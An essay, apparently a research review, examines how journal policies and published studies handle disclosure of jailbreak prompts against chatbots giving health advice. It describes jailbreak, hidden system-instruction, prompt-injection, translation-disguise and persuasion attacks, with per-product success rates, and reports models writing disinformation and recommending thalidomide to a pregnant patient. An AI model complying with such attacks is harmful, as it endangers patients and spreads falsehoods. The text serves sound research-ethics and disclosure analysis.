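Reporting checklists add to the pressure to disclose prompts. TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models in healthcare, and CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, both include items on prompts. GAMER is a nine-item checklist for medical research that uses generative AI. According to the website Journal Metrics, its third item calls for either the actual prompts or a clear description of how the researchers prompted the model, so an author could name the class of method and withhold the wording. The second item calls for the tool's name, version, vendor and date of access. With those details, a reader can tell whether a printed prompt is likely to be out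 of date, but an attacker also learns which model to try first.

A checklist is binding only if a journal adopts it. ICMJE encourages journals to ask authors to follow the checklist for their type of study, and BMJ's *Policies* commit its journals to the checklists collected by the EQUATOR network. Some journals also have their own rules. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, asks for the full prompt that produced the research results. Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* says the society's journals may ask authors who use AI for their prompts and outputs, which authors can supply as supplementary files.

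BMJ, which publishes The BMJ and more than fifty other journals, has a more flexible rule. In *AI use*, it asks authors to name the technology and explain why and how they used it. It suggests that they "consider including" a summary of their inputs and the outputs, either as a supplementary file or as information for the editor. The editor may then ask for more, "for internal use and/or for publication". This arrangement suits jailbreaks well, though BMJ probably did not have them in mind. An editor can check that the exact prompt exists and does what the authors report, then leave it out of the article.

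The BMJ's rule on code may remove some of that flexibility. *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* requires authors to supply the relevant analytical code for every research article in a supplementary file that stays permanently accessible beside the paper. If a team writes a script that sends forty jailbreak prompts to a chatbot and counts the refusals, the prompts are probably lines of text in the script, so publishing the code would publish them too. The team could keep the prompts in a separate file and release only the code that counts and analyses the replies, but they would need to separate the two before uploading anything.

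Authors share more data when a journal requires it. *Availability of individual patient data* compares clinical trials in The BMJ before and after it tightened its data-sharing policy. Patient-level data were openly available for none of 32 trials published in 2023, but for 19 of 33 published in 2025. In five other major medical journals with weaker rules, the share in 2025 ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Compliance at The BMJ was still patchy, since seven articles linked to repositories that yielded no data.

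The numbers are small and concern patient records, not prompts, but they suggest that authors will share even sensitive material if a journal requires it, and that requests achieve little. If so, a journal that requires prompts without exception will probably get them, including some that its editors would prefer not to publish.

### Controlled access to prompts

Medical journals already let authors share material without making it public. ICMJE requires clinical trial reports to state whether and how the authors will share patient data, and it accepts a range of answers, including a refusal. In one of ICMJE's model statements, the data become available nine months after publication, and only to investigators whose plans an independent review committee has approved.

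An author could adapt that statement to jailbreak prompts with few changes. The nine-month delay would give a company time to fix the vulnerability, and the committee would check who was requesting the prompts and why. ICMJE's rule covers only trial data, so a journal would have to accept the adapted statement under its own policy.

Springer Nature's broader *Research data policy* tells authors to restrict access to sensitive data, which can include data that do not come from human participants. A set of working exploit prompts fits that description reasonably well. The publisher prefers a repository that can manage access requests, and wants authors to close off access completely only if they have no other way to share the data. BMJ's *Data sharing* policy also leaves authors some room to withhold data at its least demanding level, which strongly encourages them to share "wherever legally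 and ethically possible".

These provisions allow controlled access but do not specify who should vet requests. A hospital that holds trial data usually has staff and a committee to do this, but a doctor who tested a chatbot over a few weekends would have to judge by email whether a stranger is really a researcher.

### Warning a company before publication

Security conferences expect authors to tell the vendor about a flaw before the paper appears, but an author who does so between acceptance and publication may break a medical journal's rules. ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications* warns that sharing the findings of an accepted but unpublished paper with the media, government agencies or manufacturers violates many journals' policies. These policies are mainly meant to keep results from circulating until doctors can read the full article.

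The committee makes an exception for public health hazards, where early reporting may be justified. Its examples are serious adverse effects of drugs, vaccines, other biological products and medical devices. Early reporting should not endanger publication, but authors should agree it with the editor in advance when possible. A chatbot that patients consult and anyone can manipulate into giving false dosing advice seems to be such a hazard. However, it is not among the committee's examples, and an editor might see it only as a faulty website.

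The warning covers papers that a journal has accepted but not yet published. Suppose a researcher finishes a study in March, submits it in April, and has it accepted in September and published in November. If she tells the AI company in March or April, the warning does not apply. If she waits until October, she needs the editor's agreement and gives the company at most a month's notice. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days, so the safest course is to tell the company no later than submission.

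Journal editors and reviewers are unlikely to report a jailbreak to the company whose model it affects. ICMJE treats a submitted manuscript as the authors' confidential property, and editors may not reveal even that they have received it. They may breach confidentiality if someone alleges dishonesty or fraud, but ICMJE does not mention danger to the public as a reason. A reviewer who recognises a serious jailbreak can tell the editor and urge the authors to report it, but cannot contact the company.

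The confidentiality rules also make it awkward for reviewers to check whether a prompt works. ICMJE's new AI principles forbid reviewers to upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly permit it. BMJ's rule also covers information about the manuscript. A reviewer can hardly test a jailbreak without typing part of the paper into a commercial chatbot. Authors could solve this by giving permission in the cover letter or by supplying full records of their conversations with the model.

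ICMJE tells authors to avoid contracts with study sponsors that limit when and where they can publish. An AI company that pays a bug bounty is not exactly a sponsor, but an editor could reasonably object if the terms let the company veto the article.

### Whether dual-use clauses cover jailbreaks

Some publishers do have a policy on misuse. Springer's, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, covers information that someone could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, safety or security, or to crops, animals or the environment. Springer publishes such information only if the benefits outweigh the risks, and it may take expert advice or send a manuscript to reviewers specifically to assess the danger. It declines papers that fail this test and may correct, retract or remove published ones, though it expects to find this necessary "only very rarely".

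On a plain reading, the clause can cover an AI prompt. Springer names biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats, but says its concerns are "not limited to" these. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would clearly be a chemical threat. One that produces convincing vaccine falsehoods in bulk could well be a significant threat to public health. A prompt that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm is harder to classify, because it endangers individual users and the clause is about large-scale harm. An author might also argue that a prompt is not "directly" misapplied, since a model has to answer it before anyone is harmed, but that argument is weak when a reader only has to copy and paste the prompt.

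In practice, authors and editors may not think to apply the clause. Springer expects authors to be aware of dual-use concerns and to take steps against misuse, but it requires them to declare that a study may count as dual-use research only "where relevant regulations exist". Those regulations are mostly about laboratories, so Springer wants authors to name the authority that approved the work and to describe their containment procedures if they report on material that could do harm outside the laboratory. A psychiatrist who tested a chatbot has no such approval to report and no material to contain, and may well conclude that the policy is meant for laboratory researchers.

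Funders and international bodies reinforce that impression. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, the main British public research funder, defines the risk for the biological and biomedical sciences and gives pathogens and toxins as an example. The World Health Organization's *Governance of dual-use research* describes a meeting with publishers and editors that was also about the life sciences.

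A question on the submission form would help authors consider dual-use risks. BJGG, a Brazilian geriatrics journal, requires authors to disclose whether their study is subject to consideration as dual-use research of concern. Authors still have to recognise that a prompt might qualify.

Springer's clause also gives little guidance on the choice most jailbreak researchers face, which is whether to publish their prompts. Its stated outcomes are to publish or decline a paper and, after publication, to correct, retract or remove it. Weighed as a whole, a study of health disinformation will nearly always pass, because its findings are useful to doctors and regulators. It would be better to compare the full paper with a version that omits the prompts. The redacted version keeps most of the benefit, so even a moderate risk from the prompts would justify removing them. An editor could decide to do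 so under Springer's duty to minimise misuse, though the publisher does not mention redaction.

BMJ lists no comparable policy among the roughly two dozen headings beside its *Journal data sharing policy*. The headings include tobacco, trial registration and the reproduction of other people's illustrations, but not dual use or misuse, though a relevant sentence could still appear under one of them. The BMJ also has an ethics advisory committee, which an editor could presumably consult about a worrying appendix.

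### What social science journals mean by harm

Palgrave, Springer Nature's social science and humanities imprint, uses the same dual-use clause as Springer. Its *Editorial Policies* also list "Harmful Research Content" as a separate subject. The separate headings suggest a concern with two kinds of harm. Research can harm people by describing them in a degrading way, even if nobody applies the findings, and it can give a reader the means to hurt someone, as a jailbreak prompt does.

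The best-known guidance on harm in this field is mainly about insult and stigma. In 2022 Nature Human Behaviour, a social and behavioural science journal, adopted guidance that asks editors to consider harm to people who never took part in a study. In *Do no harm, 2*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quotes a Nature editorial about the guidance, which called for authors, reviewers and editors "to respect the dignity and rights of groups and people". He notes that the guidance covers the impact of findings on others. That impact could in principle include misuse by a reader, but an editor who thinks about dignity and rights will look first for passages that insult or stigmatise a group.

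For jailbreak papers, the guidance therefore applies more directly to outputs than to prompts. If a sociologist gets a chatbot to write abuse about an ethnic minority and quotes a page of it, an editor would have good reason to ask whether readers need that much, since the quotation may hurt people whether or not anyone repeats the experiment. The prompt may contain nothing offensive, but if the editor cut only the quotation, any reader could use the prompt to produce more abuse.

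Critics of such guidance fear that editors will suppress sound findings because they dislike the implications. This objection is serious when the harm comes from the conclusion itself, such as a claimed difference between two groups, because an editor cannot remove the harm without removing the result. It is much weaker against withholding a prompt, since the sociologist can still report which model failed, how often, and what kind of abuse it wrote.

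Openness rules in social science also favor disclosure. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, revised in 2025, encourage journals to have authors share their research materials, data and code. In a chatbot study, the prompts are the obvious research materials, like the questionnaire in a survey.

Cambridge University Press publishes many journals in the humanities, social science and law. Its *Research Publishing Ethics Guidelines for Journals* cover subjects including competing interests, misconduct and libel, but have no heading for dual use or misuse. Publishers do vet articles for harm to others when they might be sued, as with libel.

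### Student editors at law reviews

Students run most law reviews in the United States, including those of the leading law schools, and they choose and edit the articles. A few reviews consult professors, and some legal journals use ordinary peer review, but specialists do not assess the typical article before publication.

An article about jailbreaks would therefore depend on the judgement of law students, who may not know whether a quoted prompt is dangerous. The board changes every year, so students who learned from a difficult case would soon be replaced by others who had not. They can get quick, free advice from a computer scientist on campus, but only if someone realises they need it.

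Submitting to law reviews carries a further risk of early disclosure. ICMJE forbids authors to send a manuscript to two journals at once, so only one editor and a few reviewers see a medical paper at a time. Law professors, however, routinely submit to many reviews simultaneously, so a manuscript containing a working jailbreak prompt might reach dozens of student editorial boards within a week, months before publication. The author could avoid this by leaving the prompt out of the submitted version and supplying it only to the review that accepts the article.

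Law reviews are much stricter about sources. Student editors check every footnote and expect a document that supports each factual claim. If a professor writes that a chatbot gave illegal advice, that document is the record of the conversation, including the prompt. An author who refuses to produce it may have to drop the claim.

Law review editors need to see a source, but they do not have to print it. By long-standing custom, a footnote can cite an unpublished document as "on file" with the author or the journal. The editors verify the quotation, and readers who want the document have to ask for it. Legal scholars cite interviews, letters and hard-to-find court papers this way. The same practice would suit jailbreak transcripts equally well, as long as whoever holds the file checks who is asking for it.

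### Why ethics boards seldom consider the prompt

Editors in all these fields might assume that a university ethics board has already dealt with a study's dangers. Journal policies encourage this assumption because their ethics sections are mostly about board approval. ICMJE asks authors to state in the methods section that an independent review body approved the research, and its rules on ethics review concern protecting participants. Cambridge University Press requires approval for research on human participants, tissue or data. BMJ's *Research Ethics* starts with the broader aim that every article should report "morally acceptable" work, but the publisher then promises to appraise the ethics of work "that involves human participants".

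If a chatbot study has no participants, the article will say that the study did not need ethics approval. This is correct, but a reader or an editor can easily take it to mean that the study raised no ethical questions.

Boards help only slightly more when a study has participants. Suppose a team jailbreaks a chatbot, shows its false advice about statins to 200 volunteers and measures how many believe it. The board will ask whether the volunteers gave consent, whether the advice might hurt them, and whether the team corrected it afterwards. It has no particular reason to ask what the team will publish in the paper's appendix two years later. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulations on human research, boards should not even count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks they weigh.

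ICMJE says that approval by a review board "does not preclude editors from forming their own judgment" about how the researchers conducted the study. The rule doesn't address what the paper discloses, and a team can conduct a study impeccably and still print a dangerous prompt.

The table sets out how the main policies answer four questions about a jailbreak paper.

| Journals | Misuse clause | Prompts required | Vendor notice | Controlled access allowed |
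|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals that follow ICMJE | None in the shared rules | Yes, "where applicable" | Not required, and needs the editor's agreement after acceptance | Yes for trial data, with no rule for prompts |
| BMJ journals | No policy heading | Summary suggested, and the editor may ask for more | As ICMJE | Editor may keep the material for internal use |
| Springer journals | Yes, and not limited to pathogens and toxins | Not checked | Not mentioned in the dual-use clause | Yes, for sensitive data |
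| Palgrave journals | Yes, the same clause as Springer's | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Cambridge University Press journals | No policy heading | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| US student-edited law reviews | Not checked | Editors expect to see the source of a factual claim | Not checked | Possible through "on file" citations |
| JAMA Network, Annals of Internal Medicine, JMIR and the Nature Portfolio medical titles (own policies) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

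## What medical studies printed, withheld and reported

Journal rules leave most of the decision about what to disclose to authors, so published papers are better evidence of practice than the rules are. Seven journal articles and one preprint, from 2024 to 2026, tested whether people could get AI models to produce harmful health content. Some teams printed every prompt, while others released a redacted sample or left out the most effective wording. Two teams reported telling the AI companies about their findings. The eight papers are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common each choice is.

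### Open prompts and restricted outputs in The BMJ

In September 2023, a team led from Flinders University in Adelaide asked chatbots to write false articles about cancer. The study, *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024), covered four models through five public interfaces: GPT-4 through both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, Google's PaLM 2 through Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 through Poe, and Meta's Llama 2 through HuggingChat. The team requested blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer, each aimed at one of four audiences, such as parents or people with a recent cancer diagnosis. They made five attempts for each combination of claim and audience, for a total of 40 requests per interface.

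ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Bard wrote 37 and Llama 2 wrote 36, without needing a jailbreak. The 113 posts totaled more than 40,000 words, and the slowest tool took 51 minutes. Copilot and Claude 2 refused all 80 direct requests, so the researchers tried two common jailbreak techniques on both, and all 160 attempts failed.

According to the article, a supplementary file on the journal's website contains the prompts, including those for the jailbreak attempts. The direct prompts were plain requests, so printing them gave readers little beyond a tested specification for a convincing post. The jailbreak prompts failed in September on both tools that the team tried. When the team tested again in December, ChatGPT had begun to refuse the direct requests but complied with the jailbreak prompts. These prompts were therefore working exploits at the last check before the article appeared in March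 2024. An author who judges a prompt harmless because it failed in early testing should try it again before publication.

Menz and colleagues were more careful with the outputs than with the prompts, which they published. The article quotes titles and short passages, and the supplement has further examples, but the team shares the complete set only with qualified researchers or policymakers who submit a proposal explaining why they want it. This restriction gave little protection while the tools still complied, since a reader with the prompts could make a fresh set within the hour. But it did keep a ready-made archive of polished falsehoods, including invented testimonials from doctors and patients, out of circulation, and that protection lasts even after a company repairs its product.

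The university's ethics committee confirmed that the study was exempt from review as "negligible risk research", although the article warns of substantial risks to public health messaging. The exemption is little evidence about those risks, since ethics boards mainly consider risks to participants.

### Who answered the researchers' emails

Menz and colleagues also investigated what happens when someone reports a failure. They first searched the developers' websites for a way to report worrying outputs, a public register of reported flaws and repairs, a tool for detecting text written by the model, and a public description of the intended safeguards. Every developer had a reporting channel, but the researchers found none of the other three on any site.

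They then used those channels to send a standard message about the prompts they had tested and the outputs they had seen. They asked for confirmation of receipt, wrote again after seven days if they had heard nothing, and recorded all replies for up to four weeks. Anthropic and Poe, the companies behind a tool that had refused every request, replied. The developers of the three tools that had written the 113 posts did not. The article does not mention a reply from Microsoft, whose Copilot had also refused every request in September.

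This is discouraging for researchers who want to practise coordinated disclosure, but the companies may have acted without replying. A large company can pass a user's report to its engineers and never write back. The message also included questions about the company's own practices, which support staff may have been reluctant to answer. Menz and colleagues said they did not know whether the developers would act.

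The companies probably had three to six months' warning before publication, which is at least as long as Lent and colleagues recommend. The article does not date the messages, but they were sent after the September tests.

The study also shows that it can be hard to know whom to warn. GPT-4 wrote the posts through ChatGPT but refused through Copilot, which suggests that Microsoft had added its own safeguards. The team used Claude 2 through a service called Poe, so they checked whether the refusals came from the model or from Poe. Claude 2 also refused on Anthropic's own website, and Llama 2 complied through Poe, so the safeguard was in Claude. Few doctors will run such checks before they report a flaw, but they can write to both companies, as this team did.

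In December, 12 weeks after the first tests, the team resubmitted the prompts aimed at young adults, five times for each topic. Bard, which now ran on Google's newer Gemini Pro, and Llama 2 still wrote the posts on request. Of the three tools whose developers had received a report of failure, only ChatGPT had improved, and it still wrote the posts when jailbroken. Copilot now wrote posts that it had refused in September, and the researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had intended the change.

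Results also varied by topic. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not write that vaccines cause autism, even with a jailbreak, but both wrote that genetically modified food is part of a secret plan to reduce the world's population. The developers may have addressed the best-known falsehoods one by one. If so, a researcher who reports false claims about sunscreen may get a fix that covers little else.

### The same prompts two years later

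Several of the same researchers repeated the test between 27 and 30 November 2025 and reported the results in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026). They took 90 prompts from the earlier study, covering six false claims. Thirty were direct requests, and 30 more came from each of the two jailbreak techniques. The team submitted every prompt in a new conversation on six consumer platforms, including xAI's Grok, which the earlier study had not tested. Two reviewers judged the replies independently and agreed on all of them.

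The table sets the 2025 results beside those of September 2023, with the two jailbreak techniques added together.

| Platform in 2025 | Direct requests that produced disinformation, 2023 | Direct requests, 2025 | Jailbreak prompts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude | 0 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (Bard in 2023) | 37 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot | 0 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
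| Meta AI (HuggingChat in 2023) | 36 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

The article appeared in JMIR Infodemiology on 20 April 2026. One appendix contains the complete prompt set, and another has 18 sample outputs, one for each type of prompt on each topic. The team offers its datasets on reasonable request. The article does not mention notifying the six companies and has no statement about ethics review, although the 2024 study reported on both.

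Gemini 3.0 Pro had failed on 30 of 30 prompts with one jailbreak technique and 28 of 30 with the other, so the journal may have printed working exploits for a live product, but this is not established. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* (2026) reports that Google released the next version on 19 February and began to offer it in the consumer Gemini app. Google told developers in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that it would discontinue the old version on 9 March. The prompts may well have worked on the new version too, since Bard had not improved on the cancer topics when Google upgraded its model in 2023. Modi does not report a test of Gemini 3.1, although the team submitted its final revision on 19 March, a month after the release. Rerunning the sixty jailbreak prompts would have taken perhaps an afternoon and would have shown the editor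 whether they still worked.

The team had a good argument for printing the prompts, because readers could already find the earlier study's prompts in The BMJ's supplement. The new information was how each product responded to them. Those scores were probably more useful than the appendix to someone who wanted to produce false health articles in 2026, because they showed which products to try first. But the scores were the study's main finding, and the team could not have published the paper without them.

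### Whether publication led to repairs

These results offer some encouragement to supporters of printing prompts. OpenAI's and Google's products wrote false articles on request in 2023, but by late 2025 both refused every direct request. ChatGPT also resisted all the jailbreaks.

The other rows fit less well. Copilot had refused every request in September 2023 but complied with nearly half of the direct requests in the second study. Google's fix did not cover the indirect requests. The BMJ supplement had been public for 20 months by the time of the second study, so a company that wanted to block its prompts could have downloaded them. If the second study kept their wording largely unchanged, Gemini's 58 failures in 60 attempts show that publishing prompts does not guarantee that a company will block them.

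It is harder to tell whether publication helped at all. Every company had replaced its model in the meantime (ChatGPT, for example, went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1), and the new models might have refused more requests even if The BMJ had never published the study. The researchers also used different websites to test Claude and Llama the second time. Menz and colleagues had written to the developers before publishing, so any improvement could have come from the private message, the article, or someone else's complaint. The 12-week retest gives slightly clearer evidence, though only about private notice, because it took place before publication. But it too lacked a comparison group, and its results went in both directions.

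The missing comparison group is a set of similar prompts that nobody published. A future team could write 90 new prompts, print a random 45, and test all 90 again a year later. If a product resisted the printed prompts much better than the others, the company had probably used the appendix to make repairs. If it resisted both sets equally well, general improvements would be the more likely explanation. The team would also need to test reworded versions of some printed prompts, in case the company had blocked only the exact text.

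### What another team reused

A more modest argument for printing is that other scientists can build on the work, as at least one team has. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried the two jailbreak techniques from the BMJ study on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and five versions of OpenAI's. The team, led from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, chose 14 misleading claims, one for each of 14 medical specialties, and tried each request up to four times. The models complied with 126 of 350 requests immediately and with another 174 after a jailbreak. DeepSeek's two models complied with 99 of 100 requests.

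The Beijing team could probably have done the same study if The BMJ had left the exact wording of the prompts out of the supplement. The team needed the techniques, which the BMJ article describes in its main text, and had to write prompts for its new claims anyway. The Adelaide researchers reused the exact prompts, but they had written them and would have had copies.

Yang and colleagues published their complete prompts and some example outputs in appendices. Their article does not mention telling DeepSeek, OpenAI or Microsoft. The study needed ethics approval because it also used 50 patients' medical records to test how well the models made diagnoses. The article reports approval from the lead hospital and every other participating site, so the study appears to be the most thoroughly reviewed of the eight, but its ethics section covers consent, privacy and the removal of identifying details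 and does not mention the disinformation prompts.

Those prompts were 20 months old when the article appeared in November 2026, a long time for a commercial chatbot. Their age may matter less for DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models, and a hospital that runs its own copy can keep an old version for years. The article cites a count of more than 820 Chinese hospitals that had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025. The team tested the models through DeepSeek's own service, so a hospital's copy may behave differently.

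### Attacks on people who use a chatbot in good faith

In the studies discussed so far, the person typing the prompt wanted the false article. Two other papers describe attacks in which the person reading the reply is the victim.

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025), also from the Adelaide group, tested the hidden standing instructions that a business can give a model when it builds its own chatbot. The researchers instructed five models to answer health questions falsely and asked each one ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four models gave false answers every time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. Printed instructions of this kind would be most useful to someone running a fraudulent health website, whose visitors could not see them.

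Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) paraphrases the instructions in some detail for a general audience, so withholding them from the journal would have protected only the exact wording. According to the article, Anthropic answered questions about the study, Google had no immediate comment, and Meta, xAI and OpenAI did not respond. This resembles the pattern of 2023, although a press office is not a channel for reporting flaws.

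In the most cautious of the journal articles, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran 12 clinical scenarios three times per model with hidden text meant to make the model recommend a harmful or useless treatment, then compared these 108 conversations with 108 controls without the text. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the injected conversations and 4 of the controls. In a smaller test in October 2025, the team got three leading models to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts.

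Lee and colleagues released a redacted template for the thalidomide scenario only. They offer the full injections and logs to journal editors or qualified reviewers on reasonable request, under controlled disclosure procedures. They also designed the experiment so that reviewers could run it on a local computer with their own accounts. Reviewers can therefore check the attack during peer review, which confidentiality rules often make awkward.

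The redaction hides the wording of the injections, but an attacker could still learn their design. The article describes the two general strategies behind them, and the supplement explains how the team delivered them in the October test. The access terms mention only editors and reviewers, which other researchers may find too narrow. A hospital security team that wanted to test its own chatbot would have to request access without any assurance of getting it.

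Readers can still check part of the work without seeing the injections. The article lists four scenarios as high harm and five as extremely high harm, which at nine runs each should give 36 and 45 conversations. The results give 45 and 36, so the authors seem to have swapped the two labels. This doesn't affect the total of 102. But readers would need to see the injected text to judge whether it was as realistic as the authors believe.

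Redaction was especially worthwhile because the article came out on 19 December 2025, about two months after the tests on the leading models. That is too soon to assume that the companies had replaced them. It is therefore surprising that the article does not mention notifying OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The researchers may have notified them without saying so, or may have thought the developers were the wrong people to tell, because the October attack assumes that someone has already put malicious code on the patient's device. But the unsafe recommendation still came from the developers' models, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recovered in one of its five conversations, so developers had something to study.

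### Notice and withheld prompts together

*'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (Schoene and Canca, 2025), a preprint on chatbot safeguards around suicide and self-harm, opens with a statement on responsible disclosure. Schoene and Canca combined redaction with advance notice of their results to OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic, which acknowledged receipt. OpenAI and Google had not answered the BMJ team two years earlier. Their reporting channels may have improved since, but two cases are too few to tell.

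The authors left out the specific prompts for their strongest attacks while the companies worked on the problem. They cite guidelines on the ethical reporting of suicide, which exist because detailed accounts of a suicide can put vulnerable readers at risk. Mental health researchers therefore already have a disclosure norm that covers part of this problem, without needing to borrow one from computer security. The guidelines apply most directly to harmful outputs, but the same reasoning extends easily to the prompts that produce them.

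Researchers can request the full transcripts if they have approval from an ethics board. The requirement is a simple way to check identity and purpose, since a board will have looked at both, but it may also exclude honest applicants whose boards had nothing to review. The authors could instead accept a letter of exemption from these applicants, together with proof of a university post.

Schoene and Canca hope to publish the full version once the companies have fixed the flaws. The plan is considerate, but unlike an ordinary embargo it has no end date, and nobody can say with confidence that a chatbot no longer has a particular weakness. They might reasonably decide never to print the wording of self-harm prompts.

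### Milder examples and methods that readers can rebuild

Authors can also reduce the risk by choosing less dangerous examples. Mondillo, Colosimo and colleagues, paediatricians in Naples, wrote *Jailbreaking large language models* (2024) to warn other doctors. They asked two versions of ChatGPT how to treat pneumonia in a child and how to make a recreational drink from medicines. Their figures, published in the Journal of Medical Artificial Intelligence, compare the answers with and without a jailbreak prompt. They say they avoided "excessively dangerous examples to minimize potential risks".

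The pneumonia question was a mild example. The drugs and doses in the answer agreed with paediatric guidelines, so the jailbreak produced information that a parent could have found in a reference book. The danger was that a parent might act on it without a diagnosis. By Anthropic's reasoning about severity, printing a prompt that yields only this would do little harm, but readers may be able to use the same prompt to get answers to more dangerous questions.

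Mondillo and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts are easy to find online. To illustrate six families of technique, they cite social media posts and a code repository where people had shared examples, which makes the prompts even easier to find. An editor redacting the article would have had to consider the references as well as the figures. The article does not mention notifying OpenAI, and its ethical statement is a general promise that the authors take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

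A jailbreak is hardest to redact when it is a procedure. *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test in which Rutgers University researchers took 1,000 requests about self-harm, violence and drugs from a public dataset, translated them into Spanish and Hindi, and disguised each version in two ways. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 83% of the disguised requests in Hindi, 67% in English and 60% in Spanish. Without the disguise, it gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in any language.

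The article explains both disguises and gives examples, so a competent programmer could probably rebuild the attack from the methods section. The team says it intends to release the 1,000 test cases and will share the model's responses on reasonable request. Withholding the test cases would have achieved little, since the original requests are already public. To protect the technique, the team would have had to omit its methods, and no journal could have assessed the study without them. Publishing was easier to justify because machine learning researchers had already described the general approach and the team had collected its data in April 2024, about two years before the article appeared.

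Joshi states that the study followed OpenAI's usage policies and did not need ethics board approval, since the only people involved were the authors. The article does not say whether the team told OpenAI about the difference between languages. Reporting it would have been worthwhile even without sharing the prompts, because a company can act on knowing that its safeguards are weaker in Hindi.

### The choices compared

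The table shows what each team disclosed. "Not mentioned" means the paper does not cover the point, though the team may have addressed it privately.

| Study | Prompts | Outputs | Notice to companies | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menz and colleagues, The BMJ | Public, in the supplement | Examples public, full set on request with a proposal | Yes, before publication | Committee confirmed exemption |
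| Modi, JMIR Infodemiology | Complete set public | 18 examples public, datasets on request | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek study | Complete set public | Examples public | Not mentioned | Approval for the use of patient records |
| Modi and colleagues, Annals of Internal Medicine | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Lee and colleagues, JAMA Network Open | One redacted template public, the rest for editors and reviewers | Dialogue examples public, full logs for editors and reviewers | Not mentioned | Exempt, as there were no participants |
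| Schoene and Canca, preprint | Strongest prompts withheld | Full transcripts for researchers with ethics approval | Yes, and the companies acknowledged it | Not mentioned |
| Mondillo and colleagues, Journal of Medical Artificial Intelligence | Technique named, with figures comparing answers | Shown in the figures | Not mentioned | General statement only |
| Joshi, JMIR Formative Research | Method described, test cases promised | A few examples public, the rest on request | Not mentioned | Not required |

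Telling the companies and withholding the prompts are separate decisions, so a journal that asks authors about only one of these precautions will learn little about the other. Menz and colleagues wrote to the developers and then published the prompts, much as a security researcher publishes a flaw after an embargo. Lee and colleagues withheld their prompts and report no contact with anyone.

Ethics review had no visible influence on either decision. The papers that explain an exemption or approval refer to participants or patient records. Lee and colleagues come closest to connecting ethics review with misuse. Immediately after noting their exemption, they say that their ethical safeguards were about preventing misuse of the injections, but they appear to have adopted those safeguards on their own initiative.

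How much a team withheld seems to depend on the kind of harm it studied. The two teams that withheld working prompts were studying dangerous prescriptions and self-harm, where one bad answer could kill somebody. Those that printed complete sets were studying disinformation, which usually does harm through volume and which several chatbots would write on request anyway. The Rutgers study is the main exception, because it described its method openly even though its requests included self-harm and violence.

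## What social science, humanities and legal studies printed and withheld

Most of the medical teams could have left out their prompts and kept their findings, because what mattered was the advice the chatbot gave. Withholding a prompt takes more away from a paper in social science, the humanities or law, where the wording is often what is being studied. A psychologist who tests whether flattery works on a chatbot has to show readers the flattery, a literary scholar interprets a particular text, and a lawyer may have to prove that a particular request produced a particular answer.

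### Persuasion experiments at the Wharton School

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion work on a language model. The principles are authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). Cialdini was a co-author, and most of the others were at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They posted the study on SSRN, a public archive of social science preprints.

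The team asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle and request, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length and tone that omitted or neutralised it. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used a principle.

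The group now calls that study preliminary. Its current results are in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS in May. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. In every conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances, including a steroid and an opiate. They started from official US lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, ran a pilot, and chose the six from substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained how to make. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

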